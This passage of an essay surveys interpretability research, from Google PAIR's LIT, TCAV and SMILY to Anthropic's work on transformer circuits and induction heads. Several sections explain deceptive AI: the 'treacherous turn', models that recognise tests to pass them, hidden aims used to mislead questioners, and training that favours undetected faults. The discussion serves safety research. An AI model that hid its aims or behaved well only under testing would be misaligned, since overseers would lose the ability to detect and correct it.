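Each edit is a small experiment in which the person changes a word and observes what the model does. The saliency map only suggested which words to change, which is useful even to someone who doubts that such maps are accurate. But two edits to one sentence can't show that the model handles negation well in general. The model also got all 56 sentences right, but if we treat them as a random sample, a model that gets about 5% of such sentences wrong would have a one-in-twenty chance of doing the same. And a search for "not"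 misses sentences that use "never" or "hardly".

### Pronouns and occupations

The second case study looked for gender bias in a model for coreference, the task of working out which words refer to the same person. It used test sentences from the Winogender dataset, each with a worker, another person and a pronoun, such as "The technician told the customer that she had finished the repair." The model gives one probability that "she" is the technician and another that "she" is the customer.

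Tenney and colleagues first compared pairs of examples side by side to see how the pronoun affected the prediction. They then used US labour statistics to select occupations in which women hold fewer than 25% of the jobs, and split the results by pronoun and by correct answer. When the pronoun referred to the worker, the model resolved 83% of male pronouns correctly but only 37.5% of female ones.

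Winogender's sentences come in sets that differ only in the pronoun, so a difference in topic or grammar can't explain the gap. This is the main strength of counterfactual testing for bias. In ordinary text, sentences about female technicians might also be longer or rarer, making it hard to tell which difference caused the errors. In a measure of overall accuracy, the good results for male pronouns would have partly hidden the bad results for female ones.

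The test gives little evidence of how often the model would make this mistake in ordinary text, where other clues may help it. It also doesn't correct the model. Wexler and Tenney suggested that a developer who found such a bias could then use MinDiff, a training method for reducing differences in a model's performance between groups.

### The What-If Tool

Wexler had already worked on counterfactual testing for models that use tables of data, such as loan applications. *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that lets users change one value in a person's record and run the model again, for example to see whether an applicant would have got a loan if she were male.

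The tool can also search in the other direction. For an applicant whom the model turned down, it finds the most similar applicant whom the model accepted. Wexler and colleagues called this second applicant a counterfactual too, although it is a real record from the data and may differ from the first in several ways. By default, the distance between records $a$ and $b$ is

$$d(a,b) = \sum_{j \text{ numeric}} \frac{|a_j - b_j|}{\sigma_j} + \sum_{\substack{j \text{ categorical} \\ a_j \neq b_j}} p_j$$

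where $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of feature $j$ and $p_j$ is the chance that two random records share the same value for it. If ages have a standard deviation of 14 years, a seven-year age gap adds 0.5 to the distance.

A group of MIT students used this search to study stop-and-frisk encounters in Boston. They trained a linear classifier on police records from 2011 to 2015 to predict whether an officer would search or frisk the person stopped. Age, gender and race mattered, as the students expected. But for many encounters, the nearest counterfactual differed only in the date, the time and the officer's ID. They concluded that the officer, an input they hadn't planned to examine, was the most important. This finding is about the students' model, and it is evidence about the police only to the extent that the model imitated officers' decisions well.

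In another case, a researcher at a large technology company plotted how a model's prediction changed as one feature varied. The line was flat for every example, although the feature should have mattered a great deal. The researcher then found a bug that had kept the feature from reaching the model in live use and had gone unnoticed for some time.

The What-If Tool treats the model as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs. Wexler and colleagues said they chose this design because users can't always access a model's internals and, in trials, disliked writing code specific to one model. LIT keeps the editing and the comparisons between groups but is built for language, where the input and output may each be a whole paragraph. It can also display gradients, embeddings and attention when the user's code supplies them. The What-If Tool handles more data, with about 100,000 rows of a typical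 table on an ordinary laptop, compared with about 10,000 examples in the first version of LIT. It also lets users set a separate cut-off score for each group, which LIT didn't at first, so that, for example, the model predicts high incomes for similar shares of men and women.

### Tracing an error to training examples

In the third case study, Tenney and colleagues used T5, a Google model, to summarise news articles. They picked a summary of middling quality and found the phrase "alastair cook was replaces as captain by former captain". (Cook is an English cricketer.) LIT showed that the model had given the word "by" a probability of 28.7% at that point, which they considered high.

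Tenney and colleagues looked for a cause using a module that searches the training data for similar examples by comparing vectors from the part of T5 that writes the summary. Among the 25 nearest examples, "captain" appeared 34 times, "former" 16 times and "replaced by" three times. They took this to suggest that the training data had given the model a strong tendency towards the faulty phrase.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The search looks for examples similar to a summary about a captain, so it would probably find many that mention captains, whether or not those examples caused the error. Comparing them with the neighbours of a correct summary on the same subject would have helped. The direct test would be to remove the 25 examples, retrain the model and check whether the error disappears, but that would be far too slow for an interactive tool.

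### What LIT leaves open

A developer who repeats the coreference study learns that the model often fails with female technicians, but not how the network produces the failure. The vector for "technician" may already carry a male association, or the vectors may be neutral and a later layer combines them in a biased way. Both would give the same table of results. The embeddings and attention modules display some of the intermediate values, but a large attention weight shows only that one word's vector draws on another's, not what later layers do with the information.

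This is enough for many developers, who can add sentences about female technicians to the training data and run the test again without knowing which layer was at fault. Not knowing the layer is a more serious gap when the concern is inputs that nobody has thought to try, because LIT only shows behaviour on examples that someone has loaded or generated.

Tenney and colleagues also listed practical limits. LIT is a tool for evaluating models, so it isn't directly useful for monitoring them during training. Its limit of about 10,000 examples made it unsuitable for very large datasets. For those, they pointed to offline tools that give up interactivity to handle more data.

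### From sentences to tables, images and prompts

The team released two new versions and a minor update in 2021, and one more version at the end of 2022. PAIR's *lit-annoucements* dates version 0.3 to April 2021 and version 0.4 to November 2021. Version 0.3 ran inside the notebooks that data scientists use to write and test code. According to PAIR's *Releases*, version 0.4 added TCAV, early support for images and tables, and generators that look for the smallest change to an input that flips the prediction. It also adopted the What-If Tool's separate cut-offs for different groups.

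In December 2022, with version 0.5, the team renamed LIT the Learning Interpretability Tool because it no longer dealt only with language. The same version raised the practical limit to 100,000 examples.

By then, developers were starting to use language models in a different way. They no longer had to train a classifier for each task and could write a prompt, a set of instructions and examples for a general model to follow. Version 1.1 added **sequence salience** for this purpose. Tenney, Mullins and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience*, explained how it works. The user selects part of the model's output, and LIT scores every earlier piece of text by its gradient. If $y$ is the model's score for the selected output and $e_i$ is the embedding of piece $i$, one of the two available measures is the length of the gradient,

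$$s_i = \left\lVert \frac{\partial y}{\partial e_i} \right\rVert_2$$

A prompt may contain thousands of pieces, so LIT adds up the scores within each word, sentence or paragraph and colours the text by the totals. Adding the scores makes longer passages look more important. A sentence of 20 pieces that score 0.1 each totals 2, while a phrase of three pieces that score 0.5 each totals 1.5. The researchers acknowledged this bias but did not find it a major problem in the cases they tried.

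They illustrated the method with a prompt for recommending dishes, which contained three worked examples. The model had to assess a quiche for someone who liked cheese but couldn't eat eggs. Its output mentioned the eggs but still called the quiche "worth trying". When the developer selected this recommendation, the map highlighted a line in the second worked example, about onion soup for a person who disliked onions. That line correctly mentioned the onions, but the next one read "You have to try it", probably because of a copying mistake. The map highlighted the right part of the prompt, but a person still had to spot the mistake. With only three short examples, a careful reader might have found it without the map.

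A second example, about a school mathematics problem, went less well. The model had chosen the right numbers but calculated the wrong result, and the salience map was spread evenly over the earlier steps. The developer removed some calculation notes from the prompt to try to focus the model. The map then concentrated on the relevant numbers, but the answer was still wrong. Tenney, Mullins and colleagues acknowledged that most salience methods "do not causally predict model behavior" but wrote that they can still guide a developer to what is likely to matter.

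Version 1.3, which SourceForge (2024) dates to 22 October 2024, made it easier to run LIT on Google's cloud service and examine models such as Gemini and Llama there. A minor update, 1.3.1, followed on 20 December, according to Google's *lit-nlp 1.3.1* (2024), and was still the latest release in late 2026. Ecosyste.ms' *lit-nlp* then listed 6,641 downloads in a month, including automated ones. In 2026, PAIR's *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)* still described the project as "under active development by a small team". Development has at least slowed, with no release in nearly two years, although there may be code changes that have not yet been released.

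## The case for explanations designed around their users

LIT and TCAV both leave most of what happens inside a network unexplained, which Been Kim thought was acceptable. In her 2019 interview with Quanta Magazine, she divided interpretability into two branches. In the first, researchers study a neural network scientifically and try to understand it in detail. In the second, which she called "interpretability for responsible AI" and had mostly worked on, they try to understand a model just well enough to use it safely.

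She compared this to using a chainsaw. She doesn't fully understand how a chainsaw works, but she can learn from its manual how to avoid cutting her finger, so she would rather use it than spend five hours with a handsaw, which is easier to understand.

### From affected people to useful explanations

The argument starts with models that already affect people. Kim told Quanta that organisations everywhere, including Google, had built models without considering interpretability and were using them for important purposes. She doubted that anyone could persuade them to switch to more transparent models, so she worked on methods that explain existing ones. The law gives another reason to explain existing systems. *Machine Learning Techniques for Accountability*, by Kim and Doshi-Velez, noted that courts and regulators would have to deal with the behaviour of AI systems. It treated inspecting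 a finished model as only one way to hold such systems to account, alongside open data and software, testing before and after release, and properties that designers can guarantee.

The next premise is that the people affected need to know enough to use, contest or correct a model. Kelley and Woodruff, in *Advancing Explainability Through AI Literacy and Design*, imagine a woman named Britni who earns money from routes she publishes in an app. The app suspends her most popular route "due to safety concerns", although in her experience it is very safe, and she sets out to challenge the decision. She needs to know what danger the suspension was based on so that she can check whether it exists on her route, and a list of gradients would be useless for that.

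People also reason in everyday concepts. Kim told Quanta that people say "a dog with really puffy hair" and don't list the colour values of pixels 100 to 200. She was responding to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who she said considered neural networks very interpretable already because anyone can look up the value at every node. Kim said this suits computers. She writes on her website that the language between people and machines should make sense to everyone, however much they know about machine learning. For experts, everyday concepts are those of their profession. Kim found that doctors often arrived with a list of concepts they wanted to test and didn't want a machine to choose for them.

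These premises imply that an explanation should use its audience's concepts, and that researchers should judge it by what the audience can do with it.

The step most open to doubt is the one from how people think to how a network should be explained. Kim justified it in 2019 by saying that doctors can rely more safely on a cancer model if it uses the same features they do, such as fused glands, and not a bluish tint in some of the images. This works well for catching a model that relies on something a doctor knows to be irrelevant, but less well when the network is right for reasons that no doctor has a word for, because an accurate model may then look suspect.

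### Three ways to test an explanation

If explanations are judged by their usefulness, researchers need a way to measure it. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that the field mostly relied on "you'll know it when you see it." They defined interpretability as the ability to explain something to a human or present it in terms a human can understand, so a method is interpretable only if someone can understand it.

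They thought a system needed explaining when its designers couldn't write down everything they wanted from it. An explanation gives people a chance to notice what the designers left out. A bank may want its loan model to be fair without being able to define every kind of unfairness. A clinical system may aim to lower cholesterol and ignore whether patients will keep to the treatment. Nobody can list every situation in which a self-driving car might fail. By contrast, a machine that sorts letters by postal code doesn't need explaining, because its errors have no serious consequences or because people have tested such machines thoroughly.

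Doshi-Velez and Kim called this **incompleteness** and distinguished it from uncertainty. Engineers can calculate how uncertain an estimate of a missile's position is, but they can't do this for a requirement that nobody has thought of.

They proposed three levels of evaluation.

| Level | People | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | The intended users | The real task, or a shorter version of it | Doctors diagnose patients with the help of an explanation |
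| Human-grounded | Often lay people | A simplified task | Participants see an input and an explanation, and predict the model's output |
| Functionally grounded | None | A formal measure stands in for quality | A researcher improves the accuracy of a type of model that people have already found understandable |

Application-grounded tests give the best evidence because they measure how well the system serves its purpose, but experts' time is expensive. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommended comparing the machine's explanations with ones that people write for the same task. Human-grounded tests are cheaper and can include more people. Participants might predict an output, choose the better of two explanations, or say what would have to change to get a different output. Functionally grounded tests are cheapest, but they depend on earlier evidence that the formal measure tracks what people understand,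 since a short list of rules is not necessarily clearer than a long one.

Doshi-Velez and Kim's main advice was to match the evaluation to the claim. A researcher who claims that a method helps doctors should test it with doctors or with people doing a closely related task. By this standard, the first evidence for TCAV was modest, because the caption experiment never showed TCAV scores to users.

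The tests also differ in how much they reveal about an explanation's accuracy. Someone who misunderstands a model should predict its outputs badly, at least on inputs where the mistake matters. But people who are only asked which explanation they prefer may well choose one that is clear but false.

### An image search for pathologists

Pathologists examine tissue for signs of disease, and when unsure they often look for similar images. Cai, Reif and colleagues, including Kim, Wattenberg, Viégas and Terry, built a search tool for this called SMILY, described in *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (2019). A pathologist submits an image, and SMILY shows the most similar ones from past patients with their diagnoses.

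A network turns each image into a vector of 128 numbers, and SMILY returns the images with the nearest vectors. But a pathologist may care about one gland while the network matches the inflammation around it. After working with three pathologists for several months, the researchers added three ways to steer the search. Users can crop the image to one region, mark good results to find more like them, or move a slider to see more or less of a concept such as fused glands.

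The sliders use concept activation vectors. If $q$ is the vector of the submitted image and $v_C$ is the CAV for a concept, a slider setting of $s$ makes SMILY search near

$$q' = q + s\,v_C$$

In a blind comparison, pathologists saw more of the intended concept in 99% of the results that used this shift. The CAVs still picked up other concepts. When another pathologist tried to name the concept behind the "fused glands" results, they also named three others.

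In the main study, 12 pathologists each assessed six prostate images, three with SMILY and three with an ordinary ranked list of similar images. The researchers chose images on which pathologists had previously disagreed. Participants gave ratings from 1 to 7.

| Average rating | SMILY | Ordinary search |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of the images found | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| Effort | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Help in thinking through the diagnosis | 5.0 | 3.4 |
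| Trust in the system's capability | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| Trust in its benevolence | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| Willingness to keep using it | 5.6 | 2.7 |

All 12 pathologists preferred SMILY, but it had no significant effect on the accuracy of their diagnoses. Cai and colleagues described this as no loss of accuracy, while accepting that only a full clinical trial could detect subtle differences. The study could also have missed fairly large differences, because it had only 36 diagnoses for each version. If pathologists were right 70% of the time with one version and 80% with the other, the gap would be only about one standard error.

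The pathologists used the controls to experiment on the network and learn about it, although SMILY gave them no explanation of how it worked. When it returned something odd, they wondered whether the result was a mistake or reflected something they had missed. Some cropped out the feature they suspected of skewing the results and searched again.

The same freedom could encourage confirmation bias. A pathologist who suspects a certain grade of cancer can adjust the sliders until the results seem to agree. Cai and colleagues raised this risk, though they found no evidence that SMILY had made decisions worse. One participant worried about putting too much of their own interpretation into the search.

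### What pathologists want to know first

*Hello AI* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2019), a related study, examined doctors' first encounter with an AI assistant. The researchers interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a network's predictions for prostate cancer. According to a summary by co-authors Winter and Wilcox, the pathologists wanted to know far more than the reasons for individual predictions, including the model's strengths and limitations, its "subjective point-of-view" and what its designers had optimised it for. They compared this to what they learn about a colleague they ask for a second opinion, such as the colleague's standards and how well those fit with their own.

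A saliency map answers none of these questions. TCAV comes somewhat closer because it describes a whole class, but it doesn't show a doctor what the designers were trying to achieve. Good documentation is part of the answer, and it requires no access to the network's activations. PAIR also worked on documentation. Dixon and Terry mention that it helped develop model cards, which document models, and Data Cards, which document datasets.

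The interviews are good evidence of what pathologists want, but they can't show whether the information improves diagnoses. That question was still open in 2024, when Lee, Choo and Thilarajah wrote in *Improving Health Professionals’ Onboarding with AI and XAI* that researchers didn't yet understand how best to introduce AI systems to people without technical backgrounds. They interviewed 12 health professionals and four students about it.

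### Making a language model's work visible in steps

With large language models, PAIR's researchers could make more of the process visible by changing how people used the model. In *AI Chains* (Wu, Terry and Cai, 2021), a user splits a task into steps, and the output of one step becomes the input of the next. To turn blunt criticism of a presentation into friendly advice, for example, the model first lists the problems, then suggests improvements for each one, and finally combines everything into a paragraph. The user can read and edit the text between steps.

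Wu and colleagues tested this with 20 people from a large software company. None were specialists in machine learning, and half had never written a prompt. Each person did one task, either rewriting criticism or making French flashcards for a trip to Paris, once with a chain and once with a plain text box. Both versions used LaMDA, a Google language model with 137 billion parameters.

Participants rated the chain higher than the text box for helping them think through the task (6.0 against 3.6 out of 7) and for control (6.2 against 4.5), and they found it significantly more transparent. Two people who didn't know which version had produced which result preferred the chain's results 85% and 80% of the time. Participants reran the model without changing anything in 51% of their runs on average with the text box, compared with 36% with the chain.

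Because outside judges compared the results, this is better evidence of usefulness than ratings alone. It is harder to tell how much of the benefit came from transparency, because the researchers had designed a suitable chain for each task, and splitting up the work may have improved the model's output even for users who never looked at the steps. Nine participants also found chains more complex and harder to learn, and four had trouble seeing how a change in one step would affect the final result.

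Wu and colleagues concluded that one way to make a model easier to explain is to have it do less at each step. The text passed between steps has an advantage over a post hoc explanation because the next step uses it, so editing it can change the result. The model's computation within each step remains as opaque as before.

### The right amount of trust

PAIR turned its approach into advice for product teams, mainly designers and product managers, in its *People + AI Guidebook* (2019, updated May 2021). The guidebook drew on academic research and the experience of more than a hundred people. Its chapter on explanation, *Explainability + Trust*, advises teams to help users "calibrate their trust". AI products work with probabilities, so users shouldn't trust them completely, and a good explanation helps them decide when to rely on a prediction and when to use their own judgement. The chapter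 covers when and how to explain what a system does, what data it uses and how certain its predictions are.

This advice is sensible, but people can be satisfied with a wrong explanation. In the SMILY study, for example, pathologists' trust rose sharply without any measurable gain in accuracy, so we can't tell from their trust ratings alone whether they had become better judges of the system or just more comfortable with it.

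When Quanta asked Kim whether TCAV was about creating trust rather than understanding, she said that "humans are very gullible" and that it is easy to fool a person into trusting something. She saw the goal of interpretability as the opposite, to reveal when a system is not safe to use, and said that "trust" wasn't the right word. Her position therefore doesn't require anyone to judge an explanation by how satisfied users are. A researcher can include cases where the model is wrong and measure whether the explanation helps people reject those predictions. If they accept more of them, the explanation has failed, even if they liked it.

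This is a good reply, but such a test needs cases where the researcher already knows that the model is wrong. It also measures whether an explanation helps, which isn't quite the same as whether it is accurate. In an experiment from Kim's own work, described in AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022), people played cooks in a busy kitchen and a machine gave them advice. Sometimes the machine gave only an instruction, such as to chop tomatoes, and sometimes it added a purpose, such as making pasta sauce. The researchers made some of the advice faulty. Faulty advice that included a purpose still helped, and when players received it only during training, it helped as much as perfect advice. This is encouraging for anyone who has to work with imperfect explanations, but it also means that good performance doesn't prove an explanation was accurate.

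### Studying models as scientific objects

By 2022 Kim was arguing for more of the scientific work she had distinguished from her own in 2019. In the abstract of her ICLR keynote, *Beyond interpretability*, she still described the goal of interpretability as engineering our relationships with AI, partly through tools that explain models. But she argued that researchers also need to study AI machines as scientific objects, both in isolation and with people.

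Kim used the Go match between DeepMind's AlphaGo program and the champion Lee Sedol as an example. AlphaGo's 37th move in one game struck commentators as very strange, and it changed the course of the game. According to AIhub, Kim described people and machines as having overlapping sets of representations, with move 37 in the part that only machines have. She wanted a shared language that would increase the overlap. It would have to reflect the nature of machines and expand what people know, so it would probably not look like any human language.

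In 2019 Kim wanted to use everyday concepts to confirm that a model reflected what doctors already knew. A tool that does only this could not explain AlphaGo's move 37, because people would have to learn some of the machine's concepts to understand it. Kim later proposed, with John Hewitt and Robert Geirhos, inventing new words for such concepts.

In an essay for DeepLearning.AI at the end of 2022, Kim gave another reason for the change: many explanation tools had not worked as expected. She noted that some give indistinguishable explanations for trained and untrained models, and that even good explanations don't necessarily improve how people use a model. She blamed a trial-and-error approach in which researchers build whatever seems intuitive. Drug developers also rely on trial and error, but they have biology and genetics to guide them.

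Kim illustrated what such a science could offer with a finding from the University of Tübingen that image networks respond more to texture than to shape. If a saliency map outlines an elephant, a user will naturally assume that the network recognised the elephant's shape, when it may have responded to the texture of the skin. General knowledge about networks can therefore correct a misreading of a particular saliency map. She suggested learning about models through observation, controlled experiments, mathematical theory and "surgery" on their internals, with the study of AlphaZero as her example of surgery.

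Some of this resembles Anthropic's research from the same year, but Kim's goals were better tools and richer collaboration between people and machines. Neither the abstract nor the essay mentions a danger from advanced AI.

### Explanation as a conversation

Once language models could hold a conversation, they could help explain themselves. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) proposed that a model should actively help a person understand it over several turns, while keeping track of what that person knows and finds confusing. They compared this to a teacher adapting to a student. They did not want to replace methods that examine a network's internals, which they called "inspective". Neel Nanda, who had worked on mechanistic interpretability, was a co-author.

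The paper argues for a research programme and reports no experiments. Its examples are hypothetical. In one, developers talk to a model that has learned from a project's entire history of code, results and discussions, and the model suggests hypotheses they have overlooked. In another, a chess program works out what a player already understands, then uses puzzles and questions to teach a strategy that no human knows.

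Kim and colleagues suggested testing whether a person has learned a machine's concept by asking them to predict it. Let $c = f(x,y)$ be the concept's true value for an input $x$ and output $y$, for example whether the model considers $y$ a good answer. After the conversation, the person gives a guess $\hat{c}$ for each new example, and the researcher compares the guesses with $c$. This adapts the prediction task from the 2017 paper and keeps its advantage, since a pleasant but misleading conversation should lead to bad guesses. A controlled study would be difficult, though, because each person has a different conversation and their replies are part of the method. The researchers suggested using language models in place of people during development and real people for the final test.

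They also acknowledged that models often can't identify the causes of their own behavior, much as native speakers struggle to teach the grammar of their own language. A model may therefore give a false account of itself without intending to deceive.

Kim and colleagues' largest concession is that agentic interpretability might be the wrong tool for models that intend to deceive. A conversation may miss important behaviour, and a model with hidden aims could use the conversation to mislead the person. They wrote that inspective methods may be a better fit for "high-stakes, safety critical applications", such as checking a model for hidden goals. They thought that the most advanced models of mid-2025 did not consistently show severe, overt deception, and that this gave people time to catch up.

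They still saw a possible use for conversation with a deceptive model. Researchers could question it while changing its internal activations, much as neurosurgeons talk to patients during awake brain surgery. The model would have to keep its story consistent with what the researchers could see inside it, and a long interrogation might expose contradictions. But the researchers would need the inspective methods to interpret the activations well enough to recognise a contradiction.

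## The case for reverse-engineering networks to make AI safe

Kim and colleagues conceded in 2025 that a model with hidden aims might mislead the person questioning it. Anthropic's researchers had started from that possibility in 2021. Chris Olah, who led their first project on language-model circuits, set out the argument that year in *Interpretability*, a call for research proposals he wrote for the funder Open Philanthropy.

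### Faults that tests could miss

Olah divided the possible safety failures of neural networks into known and unknown problems. Developers can anticipate or easily observe a known problem, so they can test for it and use human feedback to train it away. An unknown problem is one that nobody thought to test for.

A model may also behave well in training and then fail in a new situation. In the extreme case, the "treacherous turn", the model understands how its training works, deliberately behaves well until training ends, and then pursues other goals. Olah took this case from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

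Suppose developers think there is a 1% chance that their model is deceptive. If an honest model would pass every test, and a deceptive one would too because it always recognises tests, a thousand passes would leave the chance at 1%. But if the deceptive model mistook one test in a thousand for real use, 5,000 independent tests would catch it more than 99% of the time. How much developers can learn from behaviour therefore depends on how reliably a model recognises tests, which nobody could measure for the future systems that worried Olah.

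Olah took his remedy from software engineering. Programmers read their code as well as test it, and careful reading catches problems that the tests don't cover. Olah compared a network's weights to the low-level instructions of a compiled program. If researchers could translate the weights into algorithms that people understand, auditors could review a network as they review code. Neel Nanda, who worked on Anthropic's first two circuits papers, later told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that whether a system is safe is a question about what happens inside it, not about its behaviour.

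*Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* describes another use for interpretability tools. Developers could give a model feedback on how it reached an output as well as on the output itself, which would help when a fault barely shows in behaviour. But training that penalises every fault the tools detect may favour faults they miss.

The argument is a convincing reason not to rely on tests alone. It doesn't show that reading the network is the only remedy, since a company could also limit what an untrusted model can do. And an auditor who can read a network still has to recognise a dangerous algorithm.

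Olah took his evidence that this kind of reading can reveal surprises from CLIP, an OpenAI model that links images and text. Researchers who examined its neurons found some that responded to religion, mental health, pregnancy and other personal characteristics, although work on bias had mostly focused on a few categories such as race and gender. One neuron related to LGBT identity made the model more likely to choose the phrase "I feel accepted". Google's researchers also looked for faults of this sort. Olah treated bias as a useful stand-in for a much wider class of safety problems because people could already study it.

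He did not claim that the method was ready. He called fully understanding a modern network an "aspirational" goal and wrote that nobody yet fully understood any nontrivial network. InceptionV1, an image classifier, came closest, with about 30% of its neurons explained. One of his standards for full understanding was that a person could reproduce the network by writing its weights by hand, without consulting the original. Researchers had roughly managed this for one small part of InceptionV1, the circuits that detect curves.

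### What an attention head reads and writes

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) tried to do the same for language models, starting with the simplest ones they could build. They called their steps "very preliminary" and hoped such work might eventually help people anticipate safety problems in future models.

A language model processes text as **tokens**, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer reads the tokens' vectors and adds its results to them. Elhage and colleagues call the running total for each token the **residual stream**. Because layers add to the total, a later layer can read what any earlier layer wrote, unless something in between has cancelled it out.

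Transformers normally alternate between two kinds of layer. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers consist of units much like those in the zebra classifier, and process each token's vector separately. Attention layers consist of **attention heads**, which move information from one token to another. Elhage and colleagues had made little progress in understanding MLP layers, so they left them out of their small models.

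When a head updates token $i$, it computes

$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{i,j}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the vector of token $j$ and $A_{i,j}$ is the share of the head's attention that goes to token $j$. The shares add up to 1. They come from a score for each pair of tokens,

$$s_{i,j} = x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_j, \qquad A_{i,j} = \frac{e^{s_{i,j}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{i,k}}}$$

The matrix $W_Q$ turns the current token's vector into a **query**, and $W_K$ turns each available token's vector into a **key**. The score is high when the query and the key match. If one token out of ten scores 5 and the other nine score 0, that token gets $e^5/(e^5+9)$, or about 94% of the attention.

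Of the other two matrices, $W_V$ selects the information the head reads from the tokens it attends to, and $W_O$ determines how the head writes that information into the current token's vector. Researchers can therefore study a head in two parts. The query-key (QK) circuit controls where the head reads from, and the output-value (OV) circuit controls what it writes as a result.

### Models with no layers, one layer and two

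Since everything adds up, Elhage and colleagues could multiply out the whole model and get a sum of separate paths from input to output. For a model with one attention layer, the scores for the next token after position $i$ are

$$W_U W_E\, t_i \;+\; \sum_{h} \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{i,j}\, W_U W_O^h W_V^h W_E\, t_j$$

Here $t_j$ stands for token $j$, $W_E$ turns tokens into vectors, and $W_U$ turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. (The formula leaves out some minor parts of a real transformer.)

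A model with no layers has only the first term. Its predictions depend on just the current token, so at best it learns which token usually comes next, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

In a one-layer model, each head adds a rule involving three tokens. If "keep" appeared earlier, a head can raise the score of "mind" when the current token is "in", or of "bay" when it is "at". Elhage and colleagues found these rules by searching the multiplied-out matrices for large entries. In the model they examined, 10 of the 12 heads mostly copied earlier tokens to places where those tokens were plausible.

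They also found a characteristic mistake. The QK circuit determines how strongly "in" and "at" attend back to "keep", and the OV circuit determines what attending to "keep" adds to the prediction, but neither circuit takes all three words into account. A head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must therefore also raise that of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". This is a small example of what Olah hoped for, because the weights explain an error that would be baffling from the model's outputs alone. But nobody had measured how much such errors worsened the model's predictions.

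Even these models are hard to grasp as a whole. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the OV matrix for a single head has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compared their own understanding to that of someone who knows what it means to query a large database but can't keep its contents in mind.

In a two-layer model, heads in the second layer can use the output of heads in the first. Elhage and colleagues found that in their small models, this mainly produced what they called **induction heads**.

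### How two heads complete a pattern

An induction head continues a sequence that has occurred before. If the text contains A B and later A again, the head predicts B. For example, if "Mrs Dursley" appears early in a passage from *Harry Potter* and the model has just read another "Mrs", the head predicts "Dursley", which we treat here as a single token.

| Layer | Position | What the head does |
|---|---|---|
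| First | "Dursley" | Attends to the token just before and writes into the vector of "Dursley" that this token was "Mrs" |
| Second | The later "Mrs" | Forms a query from "Mrs" and compares it with keys that represent each token's predecessor, so it attends to "Dursley" |
| Second | The later "Mrs" | Copies "Dursley" from that position and raises its score as the next token |

The induction head attends to "Dursley" and not to the first "Mrs" because each of its keys represents the token before it. A normal one-layer model can't do this, because its key for "Dursley" contains only that token and its position, not the token that came before.

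To test the theory, Elhage and colleagues gave the model sequences of random tokens, repeated three times. Knowledge of English couldn't help with these, but the induction heads still attended to the right places. The weights also fit the theory, since the relevant matrices in every induction head were of the kind that match and copy tokens. Together, these results are strong evidence about this one model. The researchers later found a software bug that had hidden some of the connections between heads. A corrected diagram showed that two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attended to several recent tokens, so the basic mechanism remained but was slightly more complicated than they had first reported.

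Induction heads also show how simpler explanations can mislead. An attention display like LIT's would show a link from the second "Mrs" to "Dursley", but not that an earlier head had made the link possible. A gradient-based saliency map might barely highlight the first "Mrs". When a head gives a share $p$ of its attention to one token, a small change in that token's score changes the share at a rate of $p(1-p)$. This rate is about 0.05 when the matching score is 5 and the share is 94%, but only about 0.0004 when the score is 10. The more the head concentrates its attention on one token, the less important the first "Mrs" appears, although the match would fail without it.

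### From copying to in-context learning

Language models predict text better when they have more preceding text to work from, an ability called in-context learning. It lets a user teach a model a task by putting a few examples in the prompt. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that induction heads, or looser versions that match similar tokens as well as identical ones, produce most of the in-context learning in large models.

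They measured in-context learning by comparing the model's loss at two points in a text:

$$\text{score} = L_{500} - L_{50}$$

$L_n$ is the average loss at the $n$th token, where the loss is $-\ln p$ and $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct token. A score of −0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. The choice of positions was somewhat arbitrary, but other choices led to the same conclusions.

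The researchers analysed 34 models at different points in their training. Some had one to six layers, with or without MLP layers. The six "full-scale" models ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters and had up to 40 layers.

In every series, models with more than one layer changed abruptly early in training. Before the change, loss was less than 0.15 lower on the 500th token than on the 50th. Afterward, the gap stayed at about 0.4 in both small and large models. Induction heads formed in the same short period. Ordinary one-layer models developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning.

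The models' mistakes fit this explanation. After the change, the models were better at completing "Dursleys" when the name had appeared before, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

The timing could still have another cause. A model might learn to combine its layers in general at that moment, which would make induction heads possible along with other, more important mechanisms. The evidence on timing is also coarser for the full-scale models, because the researchers had only about 15 snapshots of each.

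They therefore changed the design of some small models so that each key could mix information from a token and the one before it. This does the first head's job automatically, so one layer should be enough. One-layer models with this change did acquire in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it earlier than usual.

They also removed individual heads from trained models more than 50,000 times and measured the effect. In small models without MLP layers, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. In small models with MLP layers, removing these heads clearly reduced in-context learning, but the size of the reduction was harder to interpret because a head's contribution may depend on what the MLP layers do with it. The researchers had no such results for the full-scale models.

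The evidence for large models consisted partly of examples. One induction head in the 13-billion-parameter model attended to the matching words in other languages when the same sentence appeared in English, French and German. Another helped classify lines such as "purple snake" by type, and placed about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct type. Both also copied random sequences, so they met the strict definition of an induction head. These examples show what induction heads can do, but not how much of a large model's in-context learning they account for.

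Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence.

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

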